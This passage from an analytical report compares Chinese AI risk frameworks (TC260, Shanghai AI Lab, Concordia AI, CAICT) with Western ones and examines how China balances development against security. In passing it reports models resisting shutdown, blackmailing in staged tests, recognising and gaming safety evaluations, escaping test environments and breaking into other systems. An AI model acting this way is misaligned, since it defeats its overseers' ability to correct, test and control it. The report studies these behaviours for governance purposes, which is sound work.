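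The second box, on agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own, explains the mechanism in more detail than an ordinary entry does. When an agent has permission to use a network, run programs and change files, weak isolation and monitoring can let a mistake in its reasoning turn directly into a real action. The box also reports that advanced models have "many times" (多次) completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environment.

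The first box cites "relevant industry reports" and the second "relevant research and tests". Neither names a model, a company or a study, or gives a date. The only indications of frequency are the first box's reference to 个别 (a few isolated) models in the shutdown and test-gaming cases, and the phrase "many times" in the second. A reader can't tell whether a model refused to shut down in one trial out of a hundred or in most of them, or whether its developer had since fixed the problem.

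Some of this vagueness is habit, since the supply-chain entry doesn't name the countries it accuses either. But it was possible to be more precise. A week after Framework 3.0, the United Nations' scientific panel published a short brief on the July incident. 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the brief, identifies OpenAI as the company whose agents broke into another firm's systems. The panel also had reasons to be tactful, because its members come from many countries.

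In Framework 1.0, TC260 presented uncontrollable AI as a future danger and gave no examples. According to the boxes in 3.0, which are poorly sourced, some of the behaviour that would lead to it has already happened. The Framework now uses recorded incidents to justify an entry, as the Report does, but it doesn't give readers a way to check them.

The boldest new claim is in the preface, which says that AI has "already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves. It adds that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can predict and control. The preface states the acceleration as fact, without 可能 ("may") or any evidence, but treats its consequences as an open question.

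English translation can hide that difference. In the summary printed with Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the Framework warns that AI "may" show a self-accelerating trend. The Chinese sentence is firmer than that, and firmer than the Report, which in February 2026 treated faster progress through AI research as one of four plausible scenarios for 2030. The Framework was drafted with seven more months of events to draw on, which may explain some of the difference. On this subject, the usual contrast between a confident West and a China that only lists risks is reversed.

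The third new element is a call to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, a term that 1.0 did not use. The call is only to study such norms, and it sets no deadline and doesn't explain which risks are catastrophic or what a norm might require. The principles of 3.0 also promise timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", whereas the first edition mentioned only national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. The framework therefore names considerably more severe risks than it did two years earlier, but it has added nothing comparable about their likelihood.

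The Framework's entry on hallucination acknowledges that the theory of how models perceive and understand the world still needs a breakthrough. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped to draft 3.0, told state media that China lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. This would fit under the Report's heading "Evidence gaps". Wang said it in an interview, however, and the Framework's list of risks does not show how little testing supports some of its entries.

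### American and European lists

The closest Western equivalent to the Chinese frameworks also gives no likelihoods, so the omission is not evidence of a specifically Chinese habit. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It recommends that organisations document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify and consider both when setting priorities. But a hospital that adopts the framework has to work out the likelihoods itself.

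NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI looks even more like the Chinese Framework. It lists twelve risks, followed by suggested actions. But its entry on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons cites research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine. NIST took this to mean that the models of the time did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. Newer models have made that judgement obsolete, but the entry shows that a standards body can address likelihood and cite evidence briefly.

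The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but relies largely on lists to classify it. It bans some practices and names areas of "high-risk" use, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk because hiring is on the list, so nobody has to calculate a probability first. Companies that sell high-risk systems must then estimate the risks themselves.

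The Act also tells the European Commission what to consider before it adds a new use to the high-risk list. These criteria include close counterparts to all three Chinese factors, and one more:

| Factor in the Chinese Framework | Criterion in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Application scenario | The purpose of the system |
| Level of intelligence | How far the system acts on its own, and whether a person can override it |
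| Scale of application | How widely people use it or are likely to |
| No counterpart | Whether it has already caused harm, or raised serious concern about the likelihood of harm |

For the most advanced models, European guidance again relies on a list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety policies, explains that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must follow a set process to identify systemic risks. They must also always include four risks, regardless of how likely each is for a particular model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation.

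American companies' own policies often contain numbers, but these don't necessarily measure the likelihood of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that xAI's policy has a numerical threshold for malicious use and loss of control, but doesn't tie it to any specific threat scenario or safeguard. Such a number can show how a model scored on a test, but a policy of this kind, like a Chinese entry, doesn't specify how likely anyone is to come to harm.

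The genre therefore explains why the Framework gives no figures for likelihood, since NIST and the EU don't give any either. It doesn't explain why TC260 leaves likelihood out of the factors it names, when the American and European documents define risk partly by probability and require someone to estimate it. It also doesn't explain why NIST points its readers to research and TC260 doesn't, even in its boxes.

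*Risk Tiers*, a proposal by specialists outside government (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), goes further than any of these texts. It would grade advanced AI by expected harm, which takes account of both likelihood and severity, and specify in advance which safeguards apply to each tier. In the prescription example, the system with a hundred times as many dangerous errors could then be placed in a higher tier. But this approach requires estimating the likelihood of harms that have never happened, and a wrong estimate could put a dangerous system in a low tier.

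Chinese researchers have also tried to grade risks using a measure closer to likelihood. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, analyse real security cases and sort the risks of language models into high, medium and low. They adapt DREAD, a computer security method that scores a threat by its damage, the number of people affected, and how easily attackers can discover, exploit and repeat it. Ease of attack is a reasonable substitute for probability when good statistics are lacking. A standards committee could add it to the three existing factors without waiting for better science.

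## Chinese assessments that give measurements, thresholds or forecasts

Several Chinese institutions already publish the kind of measurement that TC260's grades leave out. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done the most systematic work. In 2025 it wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the "Shanghai framework") with Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation. This framework is separate from TC260's and sorts AI models by their test results.

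### Lines and zones

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, AI45Lab's website for the Shanghai framework, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, and advertises "severity and likelihood scales" for comparing them. It defines loss of control much as the International AI Safety Report does in its narrow definition, so at least one Chinese team avoids the looser everyday sense of the term.

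Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the method to 18 models, eight of them Chinese. A red line marks an outcome that the assessors consider intolerable. A yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome, so crossing it is an early warning. To draw the lines, assessors work out how a threat could arise from where a model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes it possible. They then test the models and place them in zones:

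| Zone | Position | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is lower |

In a hypothetical case, a small group with little training uses a free chatbot to try to grow a dangerous virus. The chatbot is the deployment environment, the group is the threat source, and the enabling capability is the ability to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Assessors can test this ability by giving the model faulty procedures to correct, but no test of the model can show how many such groups exist or how hard they would try. A zone therefore indicates whether a model could contribute to a harm, but not how likely that harm is. It still provides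 more than a TC260 grade because it depends on test results and comes with an instruction about deployment.

In July 2025 no model had crossed a red line. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and for AI research outside human control, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab was least sure about biology and chemistry, where it could not "definitively rule out" that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It said any further claim would need detailed threat modelling, or analysis of who might attack and how.

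The wording is very close to "could not exclude", the phrase used by developers the International AI Safety Report cites, and it is just as vague about likelihood. But Shanghai AI Lab explains what is missing, as the Report does in its passages on evidence gaps.

The tests behind this result also received different ratings in the lab's summary table, which rates each experiment on a scale of six dots. Hazardous biological knowledge gets three dots, the same as persuasion. Troubleshooting laboratory procedures gets only two, the same as the cyber tests, in which every model stayed green. Troubleshooting is arguably closer to what an attacker would need, so the concern in 2025 came more from what models knew and how readily they shared it than from practical help.

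The summary gives no margin of error for any zone, an omission that matters most for scores near a line. If the yellow line were at 50 points and a model scored 48, it could easily score above 50 on a second run of the same test. Shanghai AI Lab is more careful about collusion, in which several AI agents work together to defraud people. It ran an experiment but assigned no zone, because it could not assess the risk based on a model's capabilities alone.

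### The 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February, covering 13 models with tests up to 31 January. This version updates five risk areas but not biology and chemistry, so it adds no evidence on the least certain result of 2025. The overview table no longer has a column for zones.

The cyber tests now use 32 simulated environments, ranging from a single flaw in one computer to targets behind professional defences. AI45Lab's online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best overall score, 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The summary has no error ranges, but readers can estimate some for the simplest scenario, where every model's score fits a whole number of successes out of 17. That would mean Claude broke into 10 targets and GPT-5.2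 into 7. With so few targets, the 95% range for the true success rate on similar ones is about 36% to 78% for Claude and about 22% to 64% for GPT-5.2. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the two models in this scenario could be due to chance.

The summary also contradicts itself on whether any model got past professional defences. The text states that every model failed, but the table gives three models a score of 0.333 against defended targets, which probably means one success in three attempts. The caption attributes the successes to models with reasoning capabilities, but the lab lists one of the three, MiniMax-M2.1, as a standard model.

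The models persuaded their partners in 82.2% to 98.8% of dialogues, but any shift of opinion above zero counted as success, so these rates don't show how far opinions moved.

Liu and colleagues state clearly that they found "a distinct capability ceiling" in a separate set of hacking puzzles. The models failed tasks that required long planning and rarely recovered from their own errors. Less than six months after the tests ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ceiling may have been real for the models they tested, but the finding went out of date as quickly as the Report's statements about current systems.

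### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tracks 15 developers in China and abroad across four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It announced the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform scores each model's capability and safety and calculates a risk index. GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk indices even though some were among the most capable, so a strong model with good safeguards can have a lower risk index than a weaker model without them.

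The headline finding was that risks had "risen sharply" in a year, with the index up 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These percentages are increases in the cumulative maximum, the highest index that any model had reached so far. If three successive models score 10, 15 and 8, the cumulative maximum rises from 10 to 15 and stays there, even though the third model has a lower risk score.

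A measure that can only rise makes some sense for models with open weights, since nobody can recall the most dangerous one after its release. It is less suitable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it. A 50% rise in the index does not mean that loss of control has become 50% more likely. The index is not expressed in units of harm, and Concordia AI gives no probabilities or error ranges with the results.

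The individual tests are easier to interpret. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Even without knowing how likely an attack is, an official can use this result to ask developers to fix the models that rarely refuse. For loss of control, Concordia AI relies partly on an honesty test, which it describes as a proxy and early warning. On that test, 30% of the models scored below 50 out of 100.

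Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August the newsletter announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". The new version may account for some of this change, so readers should check its effect before attributing the change to the models.

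### CAICT's blue book

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute that helped write the L1 to L5 guide for AI assistants, is much more open than TC260 about what it doesn't know. Its January 2026 blue book on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, calls the available means of identifying and testing AI risks "seriously inadequate" (严重不足). It also urges readers to admit how limited people's understanding of AI safety is, because every current analysis is based on existing technology and known risks.

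CAICT writes that the probability of incidents such as the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons is "hard to calculate" (难以计算). This appears in a passage on the difficulties companies face when they assess the effects of AI systems, not in a study of attackers. Still, a state institute has acknowledged in writing that there is no figure for this probability, which TC260's entry on weapons does not do. The blue book's outlook likewise finds "huge uncertainty" (巨大不确定性) about whether future AI will act in line with humanity's core interests.

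CAICT reports that in its own tests, language models made things up in more than 10% of their outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%. It doesn't name the models, describe the questions or give a margin of error. Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions, since a model that knows every capital city may still invent half its legal citations. Elsewhere in the blue book, CAICT lists hallucination among the risks that are hard to standardise and quantify, so its percentages should be treated as rough indications.

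The blue book is better sourced on models that resist being shut down. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests despite an explicit instruction to allow it. With 100 tests, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 14%. The blue book also reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of test runs in which it faced shutdown. That rate comes from a staged scenario, so it does not show how the model treats ordinary users. TC260's box on the same behaviour, eight months later, named no model and gave no rate. The blue book shows that Chinese official writing can include such details, and it was an obvious source of them for Framework 3.0.

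### A forecast of one year

Unlike these assessments, a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in London in April 2026 gives a date for a harm. It came from the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2023. Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, AIR, published the English original and the official Chinese translation in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

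The signatories warn that, if present trends continue, within a year non-state actors with "minimal capacity" will obtain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. A footnote defines non-state actors as including individuals and criminal groups. The statement includes no probability for the forecast, no confidence rating and no source for the one-year timeframe.

The forecast combines two claims, that AI systems have the capabilities and that people with few resources will soon be able to use them. The evidence for the capabilities is good. The signatories point out that the best systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks in 2025 that typically require ten years of experience. The jump in Firefox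 bug fixes in April 2026 fits the same trend.

There is less evidence on access. The statement describes current safeguards as "far from adequate" and notes that open-weight releases are irreversible. This explains how such capabilities could spread, but not why it would take one year rather than six months or three years. In the Shanghai cyber tests, the best open model, GLM-4.7, scored 0.166, half the score of the best proprietary model, but converting that gap into months would require knowing how fast open models improve. The date is therefore an expert judgement. It may well be a good one, but the statement doesn't show how much the signatories' estimates differed.

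The forecast's deadline is April 2027. It may be hard to agree on whether the forecast came true, because "certain state-level" capabilities could mean many things. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't confirm it, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which has far more than minimal capacity.

The translation makes the statement harder still to pin down:

| English original | Official Chinese translation | Word for word |
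|---|---|---|
| Some damage is "now likely" | 如今已难以避免 | already hard to avoid |
| Significant damage "is likely in the coming year" | 未来一年内可能 | may, within the coming year |
| "Trillions of dollars" at stake | 数千亿美元 | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| "Millions of lives" at stake | 数千万条生命 | tens of millions of lives |

The Chinese translation makes the same English word firmer in one sentence and weaker in another, where it uses 可能, the word that also caused trouble in the IPCC's Chinese scale. Its severity figure for money is about a tenth of the English one, and its figure for lives is about ten times as high. An official who read the statement in Chinese and one who read it in English would get different ideas of how large the harm could be and how likely it was.

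### How thin the public evidence is

Few of these assessments use results that Chinese developers publish, because the developers publish few. China Economic Review (2026), which relays a Reuters story in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them. For nine models, or 1.1% of the total, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and some disclosure but no matching result for the remaining 13.

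The count covers only testing that outsiders can check, and the companies may have tested many of these models privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. It also averages about 95 releases per company, so it probably includes many minor versions that nobody would expect to have a full safety report. A count weighted by how capable or widely used the models are might look better or worse. Weighting would not help a regulator in another country who needs to see a result before a model's weights are public, because only nine releases in five years had one.

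CAICT reports that 22 firms had signed a Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments, and that 18 of them disclosed 43 examples of good practice in July 2025, such as their methods for red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses). A description of a test method is useful, but it doesn't show how a given model performed.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figures can't show that Western companies do better. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of nine companies did not answer a survey for the Future of Life Institute's latest ratings. The four were Alibaba and DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) with sharing more about their risk assessments.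 It judged the validity of such assessments to be weak across the industry.

Outside testers fill part of the gap. Eight of the 13 models in the Shanghai update are Chinese, and Concordia AI tracks several Chinese developers every quarter. But test results are less reliable when a model can tell that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu and found that their ability to recognise a test had risen in a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. Green results for deception from mid-2025 are therefore somewhat easier to trust than similar results would be today, since the Chinese models of that time were probably less able to recognise a test.

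### Standing with the government

None of these texts is binding, and their links to the state vary. CAICT's blue book has the closest links, because CAICT is a government institute. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu helped with the book. CAICT also runs tests that companies have a commercial reason to take. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how developers could register their models for assessment in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. If buyers start asking for those certificates, CAICT's measurements could affect companies' behaviour without any new law.

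Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing, but its red lines are a research proposal and carry no legal penalty for developers that cross them. Concordia AI is further from government. It launched the second version of its platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened in 2025 and President Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A launch there reaches officials, but many companies and institutes also present their work at the conference, so it doesn't amount to official approval.

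TC260's Framework has more weight than any of these assessments because the country's internet regulator guided it. Sheehan and Singer note in their Carnegie Endowment analysis that the Framework's acknowledgments include government-adjacent technical organisations and leading research laboratories. Experts who measure risks can therefore influence the official list of risks, even though their numbers don't appear in it.

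The London statement does not bind any government, and its Chinese signatories are scientists, not officials. However, state institutes do follow the series of statements it belongs to. CAICT's blue book describes two earlier ones, including a 2025 statement from Shanghai that called for red lines on how AI may behave, and presents them as part of an emerging consensus on safety governance.

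## The Chinese principle of balancing development and security

Test results can show Chinese officials how dangerous an AI system is, but not how much economic growth to give up to make it safer. Chinese policy has two standard phrases for this tradeoff. 统筹发展和安全 means "coordinating development and security", where the verb 统筹 refers to planning several things as a whole. 发展和安全并重 means "giving equal weight to development and security", or more literally, treating both as heavy.

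Neither Chinese phrase implies a trade-off between development and security, although English writers often translate both as "balancing", which does suggest one. A city that plans a new metro line and its fire exits together is coordinating development and security, and may not have to give up much of either. The phrases are harder to apply when the two aims conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a product by six months.

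### From security doctrine to AI policy

Xi Jinping presented a "holistic view of national security" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Communist Party's new National Security Commission. It extended the idea of security to eleven fields, including the economy, culture, technology and the environment. Xi said that development is the foundation of security and that security is the condition for development. He based the system on political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power.

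The Party's 2017 congress called coordinating development and security a major principle of government. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 devoted a whole part to it, and the Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan list it among six guiding principles. Officials who write about AI therefore use the same formula they would use for grain, energy or banking.

The equal-weight formula entered China's AI rules in July 2023 with the interim measures on generative AI services, having been absent from the April draft. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes that the government revised the draft significantly before the rules took effect that August. The final text exempted research that companies do not offer to the public and softened a requirement that generated content be accurate. The formula came with looser rules here because the draft had strongly favoured control. It could also be used to justify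 tighter rules in a field that has few.

### The sentence in Framework 3.0

TC260 opens the first chapter of Framework 3.0 with a long sentence about the aims of AI safety governance. Three of its clauses concern development and security:

| Chinese text | Translation |
|---|---|
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | Give equal weight to development and security |
| 以促进人工智能创新发展为第一要务 | Make promoting AI innovation and development the first priority |
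| 以有效防范化解人工智能安全风险为出发点和落脚点 | Make effectively preventing and defusing AI safety risks the starting point and the goal |

Taken literally, these clauses contradict each other. Two aims don't have equal weight if one comes first, and it is odd for a policy to put innovation first when its goal is to prevent risk.

The contradiction mostly disappears if innovation is the priority of China's AI policy as a whole and preventing risks is the purpose of the safety governance within it. This is probably the intended meaning. However, the sentence in the Framework still gives no rule for what to do when innovation and risk prevention conflict.

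The wording also follows political convention. The Party has called development its "first priority" in governing since 2002, and "starting point and goal" is a stock phrase in official documents. A drafter who uses both is showing loyalty to established policy, not presenting an engineering calculation of how much risk is acceptable.

### Changes between the editions

The three clauses were already in the first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. Its English version splits the sentence into a list, so "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" stands on its own line. An English reader could easily take this for a separate command that outranks the next line, on preventing risks. The Chinese grammar ties the clauses together more closely.

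SESEC reports that the second edition kept the section on principles but put more stress on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) described the new edition as a model that advances security and innovation "in equal measure", and highlighted its new concern with uncontrollable risks to human survival. So the 2025 edition said more about security but kept the same formula of balancing it with development.

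In the third edition, the committee borrowed heavily from a speech that Xi had given in Shanghai two months earlier. The preface repeats his description of the state of AI almost word for word. Its guiding principle, to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable, is the heading of the second of Xi's four points. It takes no guiding principle from the first, on openness and innovation. The official announcement that Xinhua carried likewise mentions risk awareness and control but does not mention innovation as the first priority. This suggests a shift in emphasis towards security, although a safety document would naturally borrow from the part of the speech about safety.

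### Ranking, trading off or leaving the choice open

An official could apply the sentence to a decision in several ways. Suppose a company wants to launch an AI agent that handles bank transfers, and the regulator can estimate the gain and the expected harm of each option. The figures are illustrative and in millions of yuan.

| Option | Gain | Expected harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 60 | 40 |
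| Launch after three months of tests | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Trial with a few hundred customers | 30 | 5 | 25 |

An official who puts innovation strictly first would choose to launch now, and one who puts security strictly first would choose the small trial. If a yuan of harm counts as much as a yuan of gain, the best option is to launch after the tests.

A fourth method is to set a limit on harm and choose the largest gain within it. This method is closest to the more detailed principles that follow the sentence. TC260 asks regulators to be tolerant towards AI research and applications, and to allow room for mistakes and their correction in new technologies. It recommends "sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. But regulators must also hold a "safety bottom line" (安全底线) and act promptly against risks to the public, the country or humanity.

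The result then depends on where the bottom line is. With a limit of 10 million yuan of expected harm, the regulator would allow only the trial. With 30 million, it would allow a launch after the tests, and with 70 million, a launch now. The Framework gives no limit and no method for setting one. It also doesn't call for estimates of likelihood, so two regulators could apply the principle to the same agent and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

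The next principle recommends preventing risks promptly in order to "better guarantee and support innovation and development" (更好保障支持创新发展). This makes risk prevention a means to growth, when the opening sentence had made it the goal, so the order of the aims is again less clear. In practice, the Framework leaves officials to decide which aim takes priority.

### The principle in other official texts

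The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on all countries to give equal weight to development and security. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that cut countries off from AI. The first edition of the Framework adopted both ideas.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 lists development orientation before safety and controllability, as separate principles. The order is weak evidence of a ranking, because it varies between documents. The government's guidelines on AI agents put safety and controllability first and innovation later, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a translation of a front-page People's Daily article.

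The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, gave the principle a firmer legal basis. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, explains that the law contains China's first legal article devoted to AI safety and development. Under that article, the state supports basic research and key technologies, and undertakes to improve ethical rules, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and promote the application and healthy development of AI. Another article of the law now includes the holistic view of national security from 2014.

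Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, thinks the AI article takes a clear position that accounts for both development and security. But the article describes what the state will do, so a company would not violate it by releasing a dangerous model. Zhang therefore calls for further work to clarify the safety duties of developers and users.

In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi himself said that China has always given equal weight to development and security (坚持发展和安全并重). The official English translation in the bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), says instead that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so foreign readers got a promise about safety without the balancing formula. Xi then compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, an image in which the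 two aims don't conflict.

Near the end of the speech, the translation loses something more important for precaution, a link between the effort on safety and the pace of AI progress. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely officials must set the extent of regulation and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (越是…越要, "the more … the more"). The English version only mentions the "staggering speed" of AI and the need for constant refinement. The link matters because people can observe the pace of progress without knowing the probability of a disaster. The Chinese sentence doesn't promise stricter rules, however, because "precisely" could also mean that regulators should avoid doing too much.

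### The planned AI Law

China has no comprehensive national law on AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, and a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon published a proposal. Under that proposal, companies would need a licence for AI on a "negative list" and could develop other AI much more freely. The list would have partly settled how to balance development and security, by specifying in advance which activities are too risky to start without permission. The State Council's legislative plan for 2025 no longer included the draft law.

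In July 2026, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up AI legislation. At the end of that month, Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised to accelerate the AI Law. According to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry news digest, he said the commission would focus on the "dynamic balance" (动态平衡) between development and security, and that the law should also coordinate domestic and international concerns, as well as present and long-term ones.

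"Dynamic balance" implies more clearly than the older formulas that the two aims can conflict and that the right mix will change. This would suit a technology about which the evidence changes every few months. But if officials may adjust the balance at any time, it is hard for anyone else to hold them to it unless the law states what would trigger a change, such as a serious incident or a test result above some threshold.

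Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed on 4 November that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and still had no unified national law. An economic planning agency has been speaking publicly about the legislation, which may be a sign that growth will weigh heavily in it. The internet regulator, whose main concern is security, guided the Framework.

### Which aim prevails

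Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China "weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". They added that the growing technical detail on risks might be giving substance to talk of safety that had been mostly symbolic.

Events in 2026 support both parts of that judgement. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Framework 3.0 recognises that users can remove the safeguards of open models and that developers can't repair every copy. Yet the People's Daily article, as Global Times translated it, celebrated Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model and a sign of national strength. Its example of security was a university-backed test of 38 models on 313 high-risk science questions, but the article gave none of the results.

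In the same week, however, the industry digest reported that China's standards authority had commissioned a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. The internet regulator will oversee it and China Mobile will lead the drafting. A mandatory standard is much stronger than the Framework's guidance. Sheehan and Singer's judgement still seems right for open models but may soon be out of date for agents.

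On a second reading, the two aims don't conflict, because a country that fails to develop AI makes itself less secure. Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security supports this reading. Framework 3.0 also counts the "development barriers" that foreign export controls create as a security risk. In the People's Daily article, the founder of the chip company Moore Threads argues that AI development must rest on "independence and controllability". There, "controllability" means that foreign governments can't cut off the supply of chips, while in the Framework it usually means that people can stop an AI system.

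This reading can greatly change a decision. In the earlier example of acting or waiting, a $1 billion measure against a danger with a 5% chance of being real was worth taking early if the loss exceeded $39 billion. If officials add $4 billion for the security cost of falling behind the United States, the threshold rises to $195 billion. The extra cost may be real, but officials should have to justify it with evidence, as they would any other estimate, because otherwise they could cite security to reject almost any safety measure.

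A milder version treats safety as a condition for growth. CAICT writes in the preface to its blue book that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". FDDI's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, from Fudan University, recommends "two hands, both strong". It warns that risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that improper governance could stifle innovation. This tension resembles the evidence dilemma in the International AI Safety Report. The argument that growth depends on safety works well for hallucinations, since banks and hospitals won't buy a system they can't trust, but it is much weaker for biological weapons, because customers would hardly notice whether a model could help an attacker.

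The third reading is that security takes priority over development whenever political stability is at stake. This fits Sheehan and Singer's description of China's binding AI rules as focused on politically sensitive content. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The government imposed this requirement without waiting for evidence that chatbots cause unrest, so China is capable of precaution when it regards the harm as serious enough.

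TC260 has also set numerical thresholds for both security and development in its rules on content. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services say that a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. The committee could write a similar rule for questions about dangerous pathogens without knowing how likely an attack is.

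Jobs are a harder case for the third reading. In November 2026 the State Council issued guidelines on protecting workers, which call for job-risk assessments of AI projects with a high impact. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that the guidelines also urge employers to give affected workers advance notice and help them find new work. Mass unemployment could threaten stability, so the third reading would predict firm limits on automation, but assessments and advance notice are much milder measures.

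Each reading therefore fits some risks better than others. Security comes first for political content, and development mostly comes first for open models. Agents and jobs fall somewhere in between.

### Balancing outside China

Western governments balance the same aims, usually in different words. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China, the United States and the European Union endorsed, recommends considering a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that maximises the benefits of AI and takes its risks into account. The first article of the EU's AI Act combines support for innovation and the uptake of trustworthy AI with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and it doesn't give those aims weights either.

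The Report's interim edition also acknowledges benefits, saying that well-governed general-purpose AI could bring greater wellbeing, more prosperity and new scientific discoveries. The evidence dilemma is also a form of balancing. The Report is not allowed to recommend policy, so its lack of a "first priority" doesn't show that it gives growth less weight than TC260 does.

American policy now resembles the second Chinese reading. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI and linked that leadership to national security. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, describes a wider Western shift from preventing risks towards competitiveness, and cites the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes. *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security* (Jiang, 2026) goes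 further and calls the balance a common pursuit of all countries.

That claim is true of the language but reveals little about policy. Yao writes that global governance has entered a new stage of "equal emphasis on development and security", in which industrial applications and access to technology gain prominence. In the same survey, Yao finds that attention to security has weakened. Here, as in the Chinese rules of 2023, "equal emphasis" accompanies a move towards development.

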